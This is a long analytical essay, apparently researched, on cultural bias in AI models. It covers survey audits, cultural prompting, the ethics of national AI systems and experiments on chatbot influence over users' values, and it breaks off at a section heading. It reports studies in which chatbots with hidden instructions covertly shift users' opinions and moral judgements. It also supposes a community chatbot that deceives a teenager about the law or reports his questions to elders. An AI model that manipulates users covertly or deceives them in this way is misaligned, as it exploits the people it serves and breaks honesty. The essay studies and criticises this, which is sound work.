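The easiest remedy is cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as someone from a given country. When Tao and colleagues did this for each country they studied, GPT-4o's average cultural distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Across the five models, the prompt reduced the distance for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

For the rest, it had no effect or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, the closest country by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. A plausible explanation is that the model overcorrected, leaving a position that was already right because the prompt seemed to call for something distinctively Finnish. The average distance that remained, 1.57, is also large, roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

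*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested more recent models on 101 questions and compared several ways of bringing a country into the prompt. It measures the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the full spread of a population's answers. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed that gap compared with asking the same model the plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the gap widened.

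| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The gaps were initially between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompts removed only about a fifth of the gap. Those prompts asked the model to predict what a third person would say, which people rarely do when they want advice. A user is more likely to mention in passing that she is from Jordan, and that changed very little. Whether it should change more is debatable, since she may not share the views common in her country.

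The gains were also uneven. The models adjusted readily on questions about religion but had trouble with those about trust in institutions and democracy. Their predictions improved more for the Arab countries, India and China than for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions got worse. The models seem to handle large, familiar contrasts between countries much better than subtle ones.

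Switching to the local language is even less reliable (see the first column of the table). It moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak the language. But language can matter a good deal on particular topics. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave models the same information about a friend's mental health in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist, a pattern earlier research had also found in people. The advice bilingual users get about a sick friend may therefore depend on which language they type in.

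### Training on local data

A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, argue that developers supply too little cultural material in the later stages of training. They used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of text from public datasets for cultural content, such as customs, local food and political attitudes. They found it in 65 per cent of a multilingual pretraining collection, 12 per cent of a set of example instructions, 18 per cent of a set of rated answers and less than 1 per cent of a set for teaching reasoning. The later datasets contain a lot of mathematics, code and science, where culture seldom comes up. The labels are rough, because even human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

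Training only on the cultural material in a dataset did not help much. Sahu and colleagues further trained a small multilingual model on the 15 per cent of a general instruction set that had a cultural label. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 points on a test of cultural knowledge and by 5 points in school mathematics. They had more success when they kept all the data and labelled it by culture, place, topic and so on. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised the social norms score by 8 points but lowered the cultural knowledge score by 1.

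Nobody had collected this text locally for the purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a well-funded national dataset could achieve. Sahu and colleagues note that other researchers got better results with carefully curated cultural data. They also found that adding languages to a dataset increased the range of places it covered but not the share of its content that was cultural.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* found that finished local models did badly compared with GPT-5.4. Asking an 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 how someone from Egypt, Jordan or Morocco would answer widened the gap between its answers and those of people there by 0.022, while the same question narrowed GPT-5.4's gap by 0.114. Airavata, a Hindi model, narrowed its gap by 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. Russia's YandexGPT was slightly better than GPT-5.4 at answering as if it were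 Russian, but far worse at predicting what a Russian would say.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the local models, because the versions of Jais and YandexGPT were small and the score measures how much each model improved on its own answer in English. A model that started close to Arab opinion would have less room to improve. The result is good evidence that general-purpose models respond better to a prompt about a country, but much weaker evidence about which models' unprompted advice would suit the people who live there.

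### Can a survey measure a model's values?

Nearly all these numbers depend on the assumption that a model's survey answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five leading models of the time and found that it often fails. Using 180 questions from international surveys, they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, yet the answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries. Reversing the answer options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

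The answer options also affect the results. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. They found instability outside questionnaires too, when they had models judge cover letters written in contrasting cultural tones. On some dimensions, the models' preferences changed sharply if they had to give their reasons first.

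Their results for cultural prompting are much worse than those of Tao and colleagues. Even when the prompt named a country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from one another. With automatically optimised prompts, the figure was 1.94. These ratios are probably high partly because national averages tend to be close together, while a model has to pick a single option. But on this measure, another country's survey would usually be a better guide to Jordanian opinion than a model answering as a Jordanian. That is hard to reconcile with a distance of 0.36 on the map, and suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of questions.

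*Measurement Validity* puts a number on the problem by calculating, for each model and question,

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the answer varies when researchers repeat an identical prompt, the second how much it varies across 30 rewordings, and the third how much the average answers of different models vary. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question, or 42 per cent. A change in the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same audit. Refusals also make measurement harder, since Llama 3.1 wouldn't answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among the most useful for telling cultures apart.

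The evidence for a general skew survives these objections fairly well. The signal in the ratio is the difference between models, so a high value means that the audit can't reliably distinguish one model from another, though it may still distinguish all of them from Jordan. Tao and colleagues put GPT-4o 4.1 units from Jordan, much further than any change of tone moved a model, and changes of tone tended to push models further towards secular and self-expressive values. Khan and colleagues say that their work shouldn't be taken to show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do. Precise claims, such as that a model is Finnish or that a new version has become slightly more traditional, are much harder to defend.

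It is also doubtful whether a model's survey answers predict its advice, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in questionnaires about their values and to state which values should take priority in concrete situations, for example within a family. The questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. If questionnaires are a weak guide to people's priorities, they are unlikely to predict a model's advice any better. The essay experiment and the mental health study are therefore more useful than another map would be, because they deal with things people ask AI systems to do.

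### National stereotypes and minorities

Successfully adapting a model to match its country's survey answers more closely could make it worse for many of the people who live there. If 60 per cent of a population agree with a statement and 40 per cent disagree, a model that always agrees will match a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. A model that agrees 60 per cent of the time and disagrees 40 per cent of the time represents the population better, but matches a random person only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Developers who select for the best match will therefore choose the model that never expresses the minority's view.

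*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found much the same pattern in six small models. The researchers trained the models on the answers of 20 survey respondents from each of 14 countries, then had them answer as other respondents, given details such as age, sex and education. Training improved every model's match with the real people's answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

They also measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries, with zero meaning no difference. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training and below 11 after it. One version fell to 0.5, so its answers for a Nigerian, a Russian and a New Zealander were nearly the same. On how often people attend religious services, the trained models mostly settled on the most common answer, which 39 per cent of real respondents had chosen.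 But one model gave too much weight to an answer that only 6 per cent had chosen, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee that a model will favour the most common answer.

These models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters and learned from only 280 people, so larger models with richer data might do better. But the incentive to drop minority views will remain as long as developers judge success by the average match.

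Prompts carry a similar risk. Yao and colleagues report that cultural prompting brings models closer to the study participants' values, but that the answers still vary less than people's do and disproportionately reflect particular subgroups. Someone from an ethnic minority in Singapore could ask for a Singaporean view and get the view of a different group. A model fitted to Jordan's national majority might well be further from the values of an atheist there than the general-purpose model it replaced.

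## Should each culture have an AI system of its own?

General-purpose models lean towards some cultures' values, and prompts correct the lean only in part. Getting from there to the conclusion that Jordan or Chile ought to have its own AI system takes a moral argument. Advocates seldom write it out in full, but most versions come to something like this:

1. Values differ between cultures, and nobody can judge between them from a neutral standpoint.
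2. A widely used AI system can't avoid taking some standpoint.
3. A people has a claim to tools that reflect its own values.
4. So each culture should have an AI system of its own.

In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Gardels accepts much of this. He thinks ideas of the good life vary too much for one universal model. He contrasts the sovereign individual of Silicon Valley with the socially embedded person of Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought, though he admits that this risks "reductive essentialism". He also quotes Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, who worries that American models shape how people everywhere understand the world, even though French and American values differ in "subtle but important ways".

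### What moral disagreement proves

The opening premise combines a claim about what people believe with a claim about what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines descriptive relativism as the view that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that their disagreements are much more significant than their agreements. It defines metaethical relativism as the view that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Surveys provide direct evidence only about the descriptive view, and their support for it is mixed, since Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities.

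The philosopher John Tilley examined eleven arguments for relativism about moral truth and rejected them all. One argument is that research shows cultures have radically different moralities, so what is right in one is wrong in another. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, replies that "morality" can mean either the judgements a culture accepts or the judgements that are valid. A culture accepts a judgement if most of its members regard it as valid, at least for themselves, but they can be wrong. When 98 per cent of Chinese respondents say that children must care for an ill parent, they show that they accept the duty.

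People who accept different rules may also share a principle. Tilley imagines nomads who painlessly kill members too old to walk, because the group must keep moving to find food and those members would otherwise starve slowly. Someone could approve of this but condemn it in a settled town, and apply the same principle about preventing suffering both times. Care for ill parents may be similar. If a Dutch father can count on professional carers and a Chinese father mostly depends on his children, people in both countries could believe that nobody should leave a sick man helpless, yet answer the survey in opposite ways. An AI system would then need better information about local care more than different values.

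The claim that no standpoint is neutral often rests on the observation that people judge with concepts their own culture gave them. Tilley thinks this doesn't discredit their judgments. If calling an idea "biased" only means that the interests of particular cultures helped produce it, then the Pythagorean theorem is biased too. If "biased" means "distorted", and all human beliefs are distorted, then the belief in relativism is too.

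These replies do not cover the kind of advice people want from chatbots. Tilley discusses only judgements about kinds of act, such as "lying is wrong", and sets aside statements that tell a particular person what to do. The philosopher Gilbert Harman's relativism is about those statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman holds that "you ought to stay with your father" implies that the woman has reasons that could move her to stay, and that she is likely to have such reasons only if she has implicitly joined an agreement with other people about how to behave. The same advice could then be correct for one daughter and mistaken for another. Many philosophers would reply that a duty can apply to someone whether or not it moves her. The dispute is still open, so basing a national AI policy on either answer would be unwise.

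### Why relativism doesn't support tolerance

Even if relativism is true, it doesn't give a people any claim against a foreign AI company. Bernard Williams explained why in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 book *Morality*. He argued that popular relativists start from the premise that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and conclude that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another's values. But they mean that "wrong" to bind everyone, which their premise doesn't allow. The most they can say is that leaving others alone is right for our society. An American company could answer that spreading free expression is admirable by its own society's standards.

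Tilley gives the harsher example of the Crimean Tatars, who in the seventeenth century raided Russian lands and sold their captives as slaves. A Tatar who became a relativist could concede that slave raids are right only for Tatars and still keep raiding, because relativism limits where a moral judgement is valid but does not restrict whom one may harm.

Most philosophers agree that tolerance doesn't follow from relativism. Supporters of national AI systems therefore do better to appeal to a universal principle, such as respect for other peoples' ways of life. Tilley finds such a principle plausible, and points out that a consistent relativist can't claim it is valid for all cultures. But anyone who relies on it must also respect members of their own culture who reject its norms.

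### The decolonial case

This principle is persuasive largely because of the history of colonialism. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) argues that a powerful company acts like a colonial ruler if it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and marginalises other ways of thinking about right and wrong. He cites one scholar's account of how colonial rule in Africa broke up a communal morality, and another's claim that colonisation led Hindus to see their tradition through a Western idea of religion. He thinks today's methods of training language models repeat this history.

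His main concern is with closed models, whose users must accept the rules the provider built in. He offers UlizaLlama as a better example. Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, made it by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili, then teaching it to answer questions about health, farming and other local matters. Jacaranda could do this without anyone's permission because Llama 2 is an open model.

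The comparison with colonialism is weaker where people can choose. Nobody forces a Kenyan nurse to use ChatGPT, although she has less choice if the health ministry buys one foreign system for every clinic. The history of colonialism also doesn't mean that Western developers may never refuse a request on moral grounds. Williams considers the objection that the Spanish had no business judging Aztec human sacrifice because they had no right to be in Mexico. He compares them to a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody, and asks whether the burglar must stand by because he is trespassing.

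Varshney's remedy also differs from giving each culture one official system. He borrows the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, right and wrong particular to a context, and admires Hinduism's lack of a single founder, book or dogma. Some Hindu schools entirely reject the Vedas, the tradition's oldest scriptures. A single model trained by a ministry to represent Hinduism would lose the internal argument that Varshney wants to preserve.

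### Can one system serve people who disagree?

The political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished thick from thin morality in his 1994 book *Thick and Thin*. Thick morality is a community's full set of ideas about virtue, duty, honour or piety, which outsiders can't easily translate. Thin morality consists of general ideas people recognise across cultures, such as not harming others and treating them fairly. Walzer's example was a 1989 march in Prague where people carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Foreigners knew at once what the marchers wanted, including an end to arbitrary arrests, but they would have had much less to add to a debate about how Czechs should run their hospitals.

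Most requests for advice concern thick morality, so a chatbot can't work with thin morality alone. If it could, one system might serve everyone, because it would refuse to help with a murder in any country and leave the rest to the user. The woman with the job offer can learn from thin principles that she shouldn't deceive her father, but not how much of her career she owes him. The chatbot could give her a neutral list of considerations, but somebody has to decide whether to include "what your brothers will think of you."

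In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo of Google DeepMind, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that developers can even identify the thin part. They argue that people learn both kinds of morality together as they grow up, and can't tell from inside their own culture which rules others share. A society may punish a breach of an arbitrary rule as severely as a breach of one that cooperation depends on. Developers who try to write down a neutral minimum will therefore bring in assumptions from their own thick morality.

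They trace the search for such a minimum to the assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They instead assume that disagreement will last, and ask how people can live together rather than which values are correct. They want AI systems that take account of context, communities that can adjust the systems they use, continual learning from feedback, and authority divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

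The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel also starts from lasting disagreement but hopes for more agreement on principles. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everybody else of it by evidence and reason alone. Building it into AI would mean imposing it. The task is then to find principles that people with different beliefs can each accept as fair. He considers several ways of finding them:

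- **Overlapping consensus.** People accept the same principle for different reasons. One person supports human rights because life is sacred, another because rights have a good record of reducing harm.
- **The veil of ignorance.** People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Gabriel expects them to choose safety, some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off.
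- **Social choice.** A procedure adds up individual views, as in a vote.

The two approaches differ over what counts as success. Gabriel wants principles that people endorse on reflection. Leibo and colleagues settle for arrangements that keep the peace, even if some people comply out of self-interest, habit or fear of the law. Their standard is easier to meet in a divided world, but a society kept peaceful by fear could also meet it. They deny that they are relativists and say that communities should customise AI within "broader societal constraints". If a community wanted its chatbot to report unbelievers, those constraints would determine whether it could, and it is hard to justify protecting a small and powerless group by appeal to stability. Gabriel's approach justifies it easily, because nobody who might turn out to be an unbeliever would agree to such a rule.

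Gabriel argues that agreement on principles may be shallow. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents interpreted these words differently, companies had produced the largest share of them, and Africa and Latin America had little part in the debate. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) is more hopeful. Younas reads a database of over 100 AI ethics frameworks as evidence that cultures already develop shared values through contact with one another. In his account, fairness draws on Western ideas of equal rights, Confucian harmony and Islamic divine justice. If he is right, separate national systems could interrupt a useful exchange between cultures. But his evidence consists largely of recurring keywords, so the agreement he finds may also be shallow.

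A widely used AI system therefore can't avoid taking some standpoint, at least on questions about how to live, but it needn't take the same one with everybody. Leibo and colleagues expect that many specialised systems could branch off from one general model. They also use "community" to cover trade unions and religious groups as well as nations, and would give a comedy-writing assistant different norms from a technical support desk. Their argument supports having many overlapping systems much better than having one for each culture.

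### Who speaks for a culture?

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka is a good defender of the claim that a people is entitled to tools reflecting its values. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) describes how a state can disempower a minority without violating its members' individual rights, which liberals have usually assumed are enough to keep it safe. The state can encourage outsiders to settle in the minority's territory, redraw internal boundaries, or run public life in the majority's language. Putting a majority-language chatbot in every school and clinic would be a case of the last. Citizens would still have the right to speak a minority language, but they would have fewer places to use it.

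This supports a claim to AI that works in one's own language and treats one's culture fairly. It doesn't settle who decides what the AI says. Williams noticed that arguments about what a society needs to survive depend heavily on what "a society" means. The claim that a society can't survive without certain values is trivially true if the word means a group with those values, and usually false if it means the people and their descendants. He thought some Welsh nationalists gave the impression that forgetting Welsh would be literally lethal. He saw a serious possibility between these extremes, that people who lose their institutions live on in a "deracinated and hopeless condition". Williams thought this would matter a great deal to a decision but couldn't settle it.

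Voting doesn't always reveal what a culture wants either. Suppose a national chatbot could answer family questions by stressing duty (D), stressing free choice (F) or staying neutral (N), and the country has three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | D | F | N |
| Liberal | F | N | D |
| Cautious | N | D | F |

Two of the three groups prefer D to F, two prefer F to N, and two prefer N to D. Every option loses to another by two to one, so the majority has no consistent preference that a developer could build into an AI system. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining people's rankings into one violates at least one mild, reasonable condition. Real countries often have a clear majority, but its preference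 doesn't determine what a minority is owed.

Kymlicka distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, while internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do, usually to keep dissent from weakening it. He thinks liberals should often accept the protections and generally reject the restrictions.

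A sixteen-year-old boy in a small, strict religious minority might ask his community's chatbot whether he can leave the faith and what will happen if he does. External protections could entitle the community to a chatbot that explains its beliefs as its members understand them, without treating them as a symptom of some problem. They could also stop the state from forcing the community's schools to use the majority's chatbot. The chatbot might tell the boy that his elders hope he will stay, and why. But it would impose an internal restriction if it falsely told him that the law forbids him to leave, hid the existence of former members who could help him, or passed his question to the elders.

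In *Multiculturalism and liberal democracy*, a Eurozine interview, Kymlicka says that a liberal state may recognise religious tribunals only if they meet standards such as informed consent, due process and the best interests of the child. He answers the complaint that such standards override a minority's traditions by saying that they overrode the majority's traditions too. Similar standards could apply to the community's chatbot. The boy should know who runs it, his questions should stay private, and a threat to his safety should count for more than the community's wish to keep him.

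The elders could reasonably object that this isn't neutral, because a chatbot that presents leaving as one of several options already treats faith as something a person chooses, which the community may deny. Protection and restriction can also be hard to tell apart, because a very small group may not survive if many of its children leave. *Collective Rights in Multination States* (2004) challenges Kymlicka's individualism itself, blaming it for the defects of his theory and arguing that liberals have to give up ethical individualism to make room for the recognition of peoples. If a people holds rights of its own, its survival might weigh directly against the boy's freedom. It still wouldn't follow that the elders may deceive him, because he would keep his rights, and a lie about the law would take from him the information he needs to use them.

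The same problem arises with whole countries. Gardels asked Kai-Fu Lee, a leading Chinese AI entrepreneur, whether censorship would keep Chinese models from reflecting reality. Lee answered that different cultural zones will censor different things. In Gardels's account, the Chinese state might suppress criticism of the Communist Party, the West has culturally driven "woke" censorship of speech about race and gender, and the Islamic world will censor blasphemy against Muhammad.

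Lee is right that Western chatbots also refuse some requests, and their makers' choices reflect a culture. But by Tilley's distinction, a practice that every zone accepts in some form may be justified in one case and not in another. Before ChatGPT existed, Gabriel argued that only a naive relativist would let whoever governs a territory decide how AI is used there. He also doubted that advanced AI would divide neatly along borders.

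It also matters who does the censoring. A user whose chatbot won't write a joke about race can try another company's, although the large companies' policies are so similar that this may offer little real choice. A state's ban applies to every legal provider. If the state also forbids criticism of the government, much of the criticism of the ban becomes illegal too, which leaves less evidence that citizens object. Lee also treats the state's limits as the culture's own, but a Chinese citizen who criticises the Party belongs to Chinese culture as much as the official who deletes the criticism.

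### Why approval may be weak evidence

One way to settle who speaks for a culture is to let its members try the system and say whether it suits them. However, the system may have changed their values by then, in which case they will judge it partly by values it gave them. Experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's values at least briefly.

Probability shows how much this matters. The strength of approval as evidence is the ratio

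P(users approve | the system suits them) / P(users approve | it does not suit them).

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of people would approve of a system that suits them and 30 per cent would approve of one that doesn't. Approval is then about 2.7 times as likely from a user the system suits, so someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it suits a given user should raise that to 73 per cent on learning that the user approves. If years of use shape users so that the two figures rise to 95 and 85 per cent, approval is only about 1.1 times as likely from a user the system suits, and it raises the 50 per cent only to 53. Disapproval loses much less of its value as evidence. It was 3.5 times as likely from users the system didn't suit, and it is still 3 times as likely after the shaping. The same pattern holds whenever shaping makes nearly everyone approve, and a developer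 should then pay more attention to the few who object than to a high satisfaction score.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, which they call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, because he can't have the grapes, though he has learned nothing new about them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning through experience, as when someone tries both city and country life and comes to prefer the country.

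Martha Nussbaum took up the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000), where she described Indian women who had regarded violence at home or undernourishment as simply a woman's lot. A government that asked whether they were satisfied would have missed the injustice. She proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy, live free from violence and plan their own lives. Gabriel applies a similar point from the economist Amartya Sen to AI. People with few opportunities may come to want less, so an AI system that learns from them could learn preferences shaped by discrimination.

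Elster's account applies best to an AI system that hides options. If the boy's chatbot never mentions anyone who left the community and did well, he may decide that he never wanted to leave. A chatbot that openly argues for staying is different because he can examine its reasons and might be right to accept them. Nussbaum's approach suggests checking what he can do as well as how he feels, including whether he can find out about other ways of living and whether he could stop using the system without losing access to his school. Critics can reply that the list of abilities reflects a particular standpoint, and that it is condescending to treat a devout person's contentment as a symptom. These objections are a good reason not to overrule him, but they don't make his contentment strong evidence about the system.

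A simple reply is that every upbringing shapes values. The boy's parents taught him his faith, and a Dutch girl's parents taught her to plan her own life. Neither child chose these lessons, but most people don't conclude that both sets of values are worthless. Tilley argues more generally that if cultural influence discredited beliefs, it would discredit all of them. According to Callcut's *Wrestling with relativism*, Williams also thought that culture and history shape a person's ethics but that this doesn't make everyone right.

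The reply answers anyone who thinks a value is suspect merely because something caused it, but it doesn't show that users' approval of an AI system is evidence in the system's favor. A child's love for his parents doesn't prove that they brought him up well, so people who want to know look at other things, such as his health and whether he can safely disagree with them. In his later political writings, Williams proposed a test for governments that also applies to AI: people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified used coercion to produce it. An AI system can also reach far more people than a parent can. A bad parent misleads a few children, who will meet other adults, while one national system could teach the same lesson to millions of people, whose approval could then reinforce that lesson in training.

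Leibo and colleagues see this danger and ask what happens when AI systems can shape or manipulate the feedback that is supposed to correct them. They answer that feedback should come through many independent channels that grow stronger under attempts at manipulation, but they don't explain how to build such channels.

The problem applies equally to general-purpose models. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for advice since childhood may approve of its individualism because of those conversations. Developers also can't simply go back to a people's original values. If Varshney is right about colonial rule, many of the values that people in India or Nigeria hold today were shaped by an earlier outside influence, and some people there would defend those values as their own. Approval is more informative when it comes from people who know an alternative. If most people who have used both a local system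 and a general-purpose one prefer the local one, and feel free to criticize it, their preference counts for much more than the satisfaction of people who have never used anything else.

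## Does an AI system's slant change what its users value?

Users' approval of an AI system loses value as evidence only if the system changes the people who use it. Researchers have tested this mostly with slanted systems, whose answers consistently lean towards one view or set of values. Their experiments measure different kinds of change, and a result about one kind is weak evidence about the others.

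Suppose the woman with the job offer and the ill father talks to a slanted chatbot. She might change her opinion on an issue, such as whether employers should have to grant leave to carers. She might change her moral judgment of a case, and decide that her neighbour was wrong to leave a sick parent. Or her value priorities might change, so that she gives achievement more weight relative to family duty. A change in priorities would have the widest effect, because it could affect decisions she never discussed with the chatbot.

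Most of these experiments report the size of an effect as

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how much people's answers typically vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts the average person in the affected group above 58 per cent of the other group. A d of 0.5 puts that person above 69 per cent. The measure lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but d also comes out larger when people in a sample happen to answer alike.

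### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

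These writers wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Few noticed the slant, and even among people whose own view it contradicted, only 30 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced. The posts favoured the assistant's view from the first sentence, so Jakesch and colleagues doubt that its arguments gradually won people over. People may partly work out what they think from what they have just written. The survey came in the same session as the writing, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. It also used a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

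In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, covering topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Live suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

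Later research on conversations gives more reason to think that warnings can work, and so that labelling a national chatbot as one that promotes national values could be worthwhile. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy questions, most of them chosen because AI had proved persuasive on them, and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's actual instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also helps.

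But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect (d = 0.46 with the announcement). The effect dropped sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence. One possible explanation for these findings is that a warning helps people discount a speaker's motives but doesn't help much against facts they find convincing or sentences they have partly written themselves.

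### Changing a moral verdict

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. They rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting an incompetent relative and a father requiring his son to become a pilot like him. After each rating, they talked in Chinese for five minutes with a chatbot running on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. For the other four, a control chatbot discussed something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

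When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. About two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again, and the averages were 4.7 after arguments for strictness and 6.8 after arguments for leniency. Ratings in the control condition hardly changed.

The effects are large for five minutes of talk, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. The control average could hide such drift, because high ratings moving down would cancel out low ratings moving up. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, their overall comparison with the control condition at two weeks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), after removing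 two outliers. Their values of d, some above 1.5, also look inflated, because d divides by the variation within each group, and sorting the ratings into high and low leaves little of it.

The change was also narrow. Participants' views on how much punishment each person deserved shifted slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. Participants could apparently come to see favouritism as less wrong without wanting the manager punished less, which suggests that the chatbot changed a judgement about the case without changing much of their moral outlook.

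Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked for a pattern across many verdicts, which is closer to a value priority. They gave GPT-4o either a rule-based ethics, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, or an outcome-based ethics, on which the best act is the one that does most good overall. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions. Ten dilemmas described a harmful act with a large benefit, and ten a similar act with a smaller one. If a person rejects a share R₁ of the harmful acts when the benefit is small and a share R₂ when it is large, the usual calculation is

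U = R₁ − R₂ and D = R₂ / (1 − U).

U measures how much good outcomes sway the person, and D measures how much the person rejects harm regardless of outcomes. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large benefits has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83.

Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on D and 0.98 on U, with each group scoring higher on the measure that matched its chatbot's ethics. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. This experiment had no group without AI, so Lyu and colleagues added one in a second experiment with 274 Americans. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, users of the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.77), and users of the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on U (d = 0.67).

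The second experiment also asked about 11 new policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, from legal abortion to compulsory vaccination. Users of the rule-based version had a higher D, and a higher D went with less support for nearly all the policies. This suggests that the chatbot's influence spread beyond the original cases, but the evidence comes from a statistical model of the path from chatbot to principle to policy, which is weaker than a plain difference in support between the groups. The outcome-based version had no such effect. Participants also judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so remembering particular arguments may explain part of the change in D and U.

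### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

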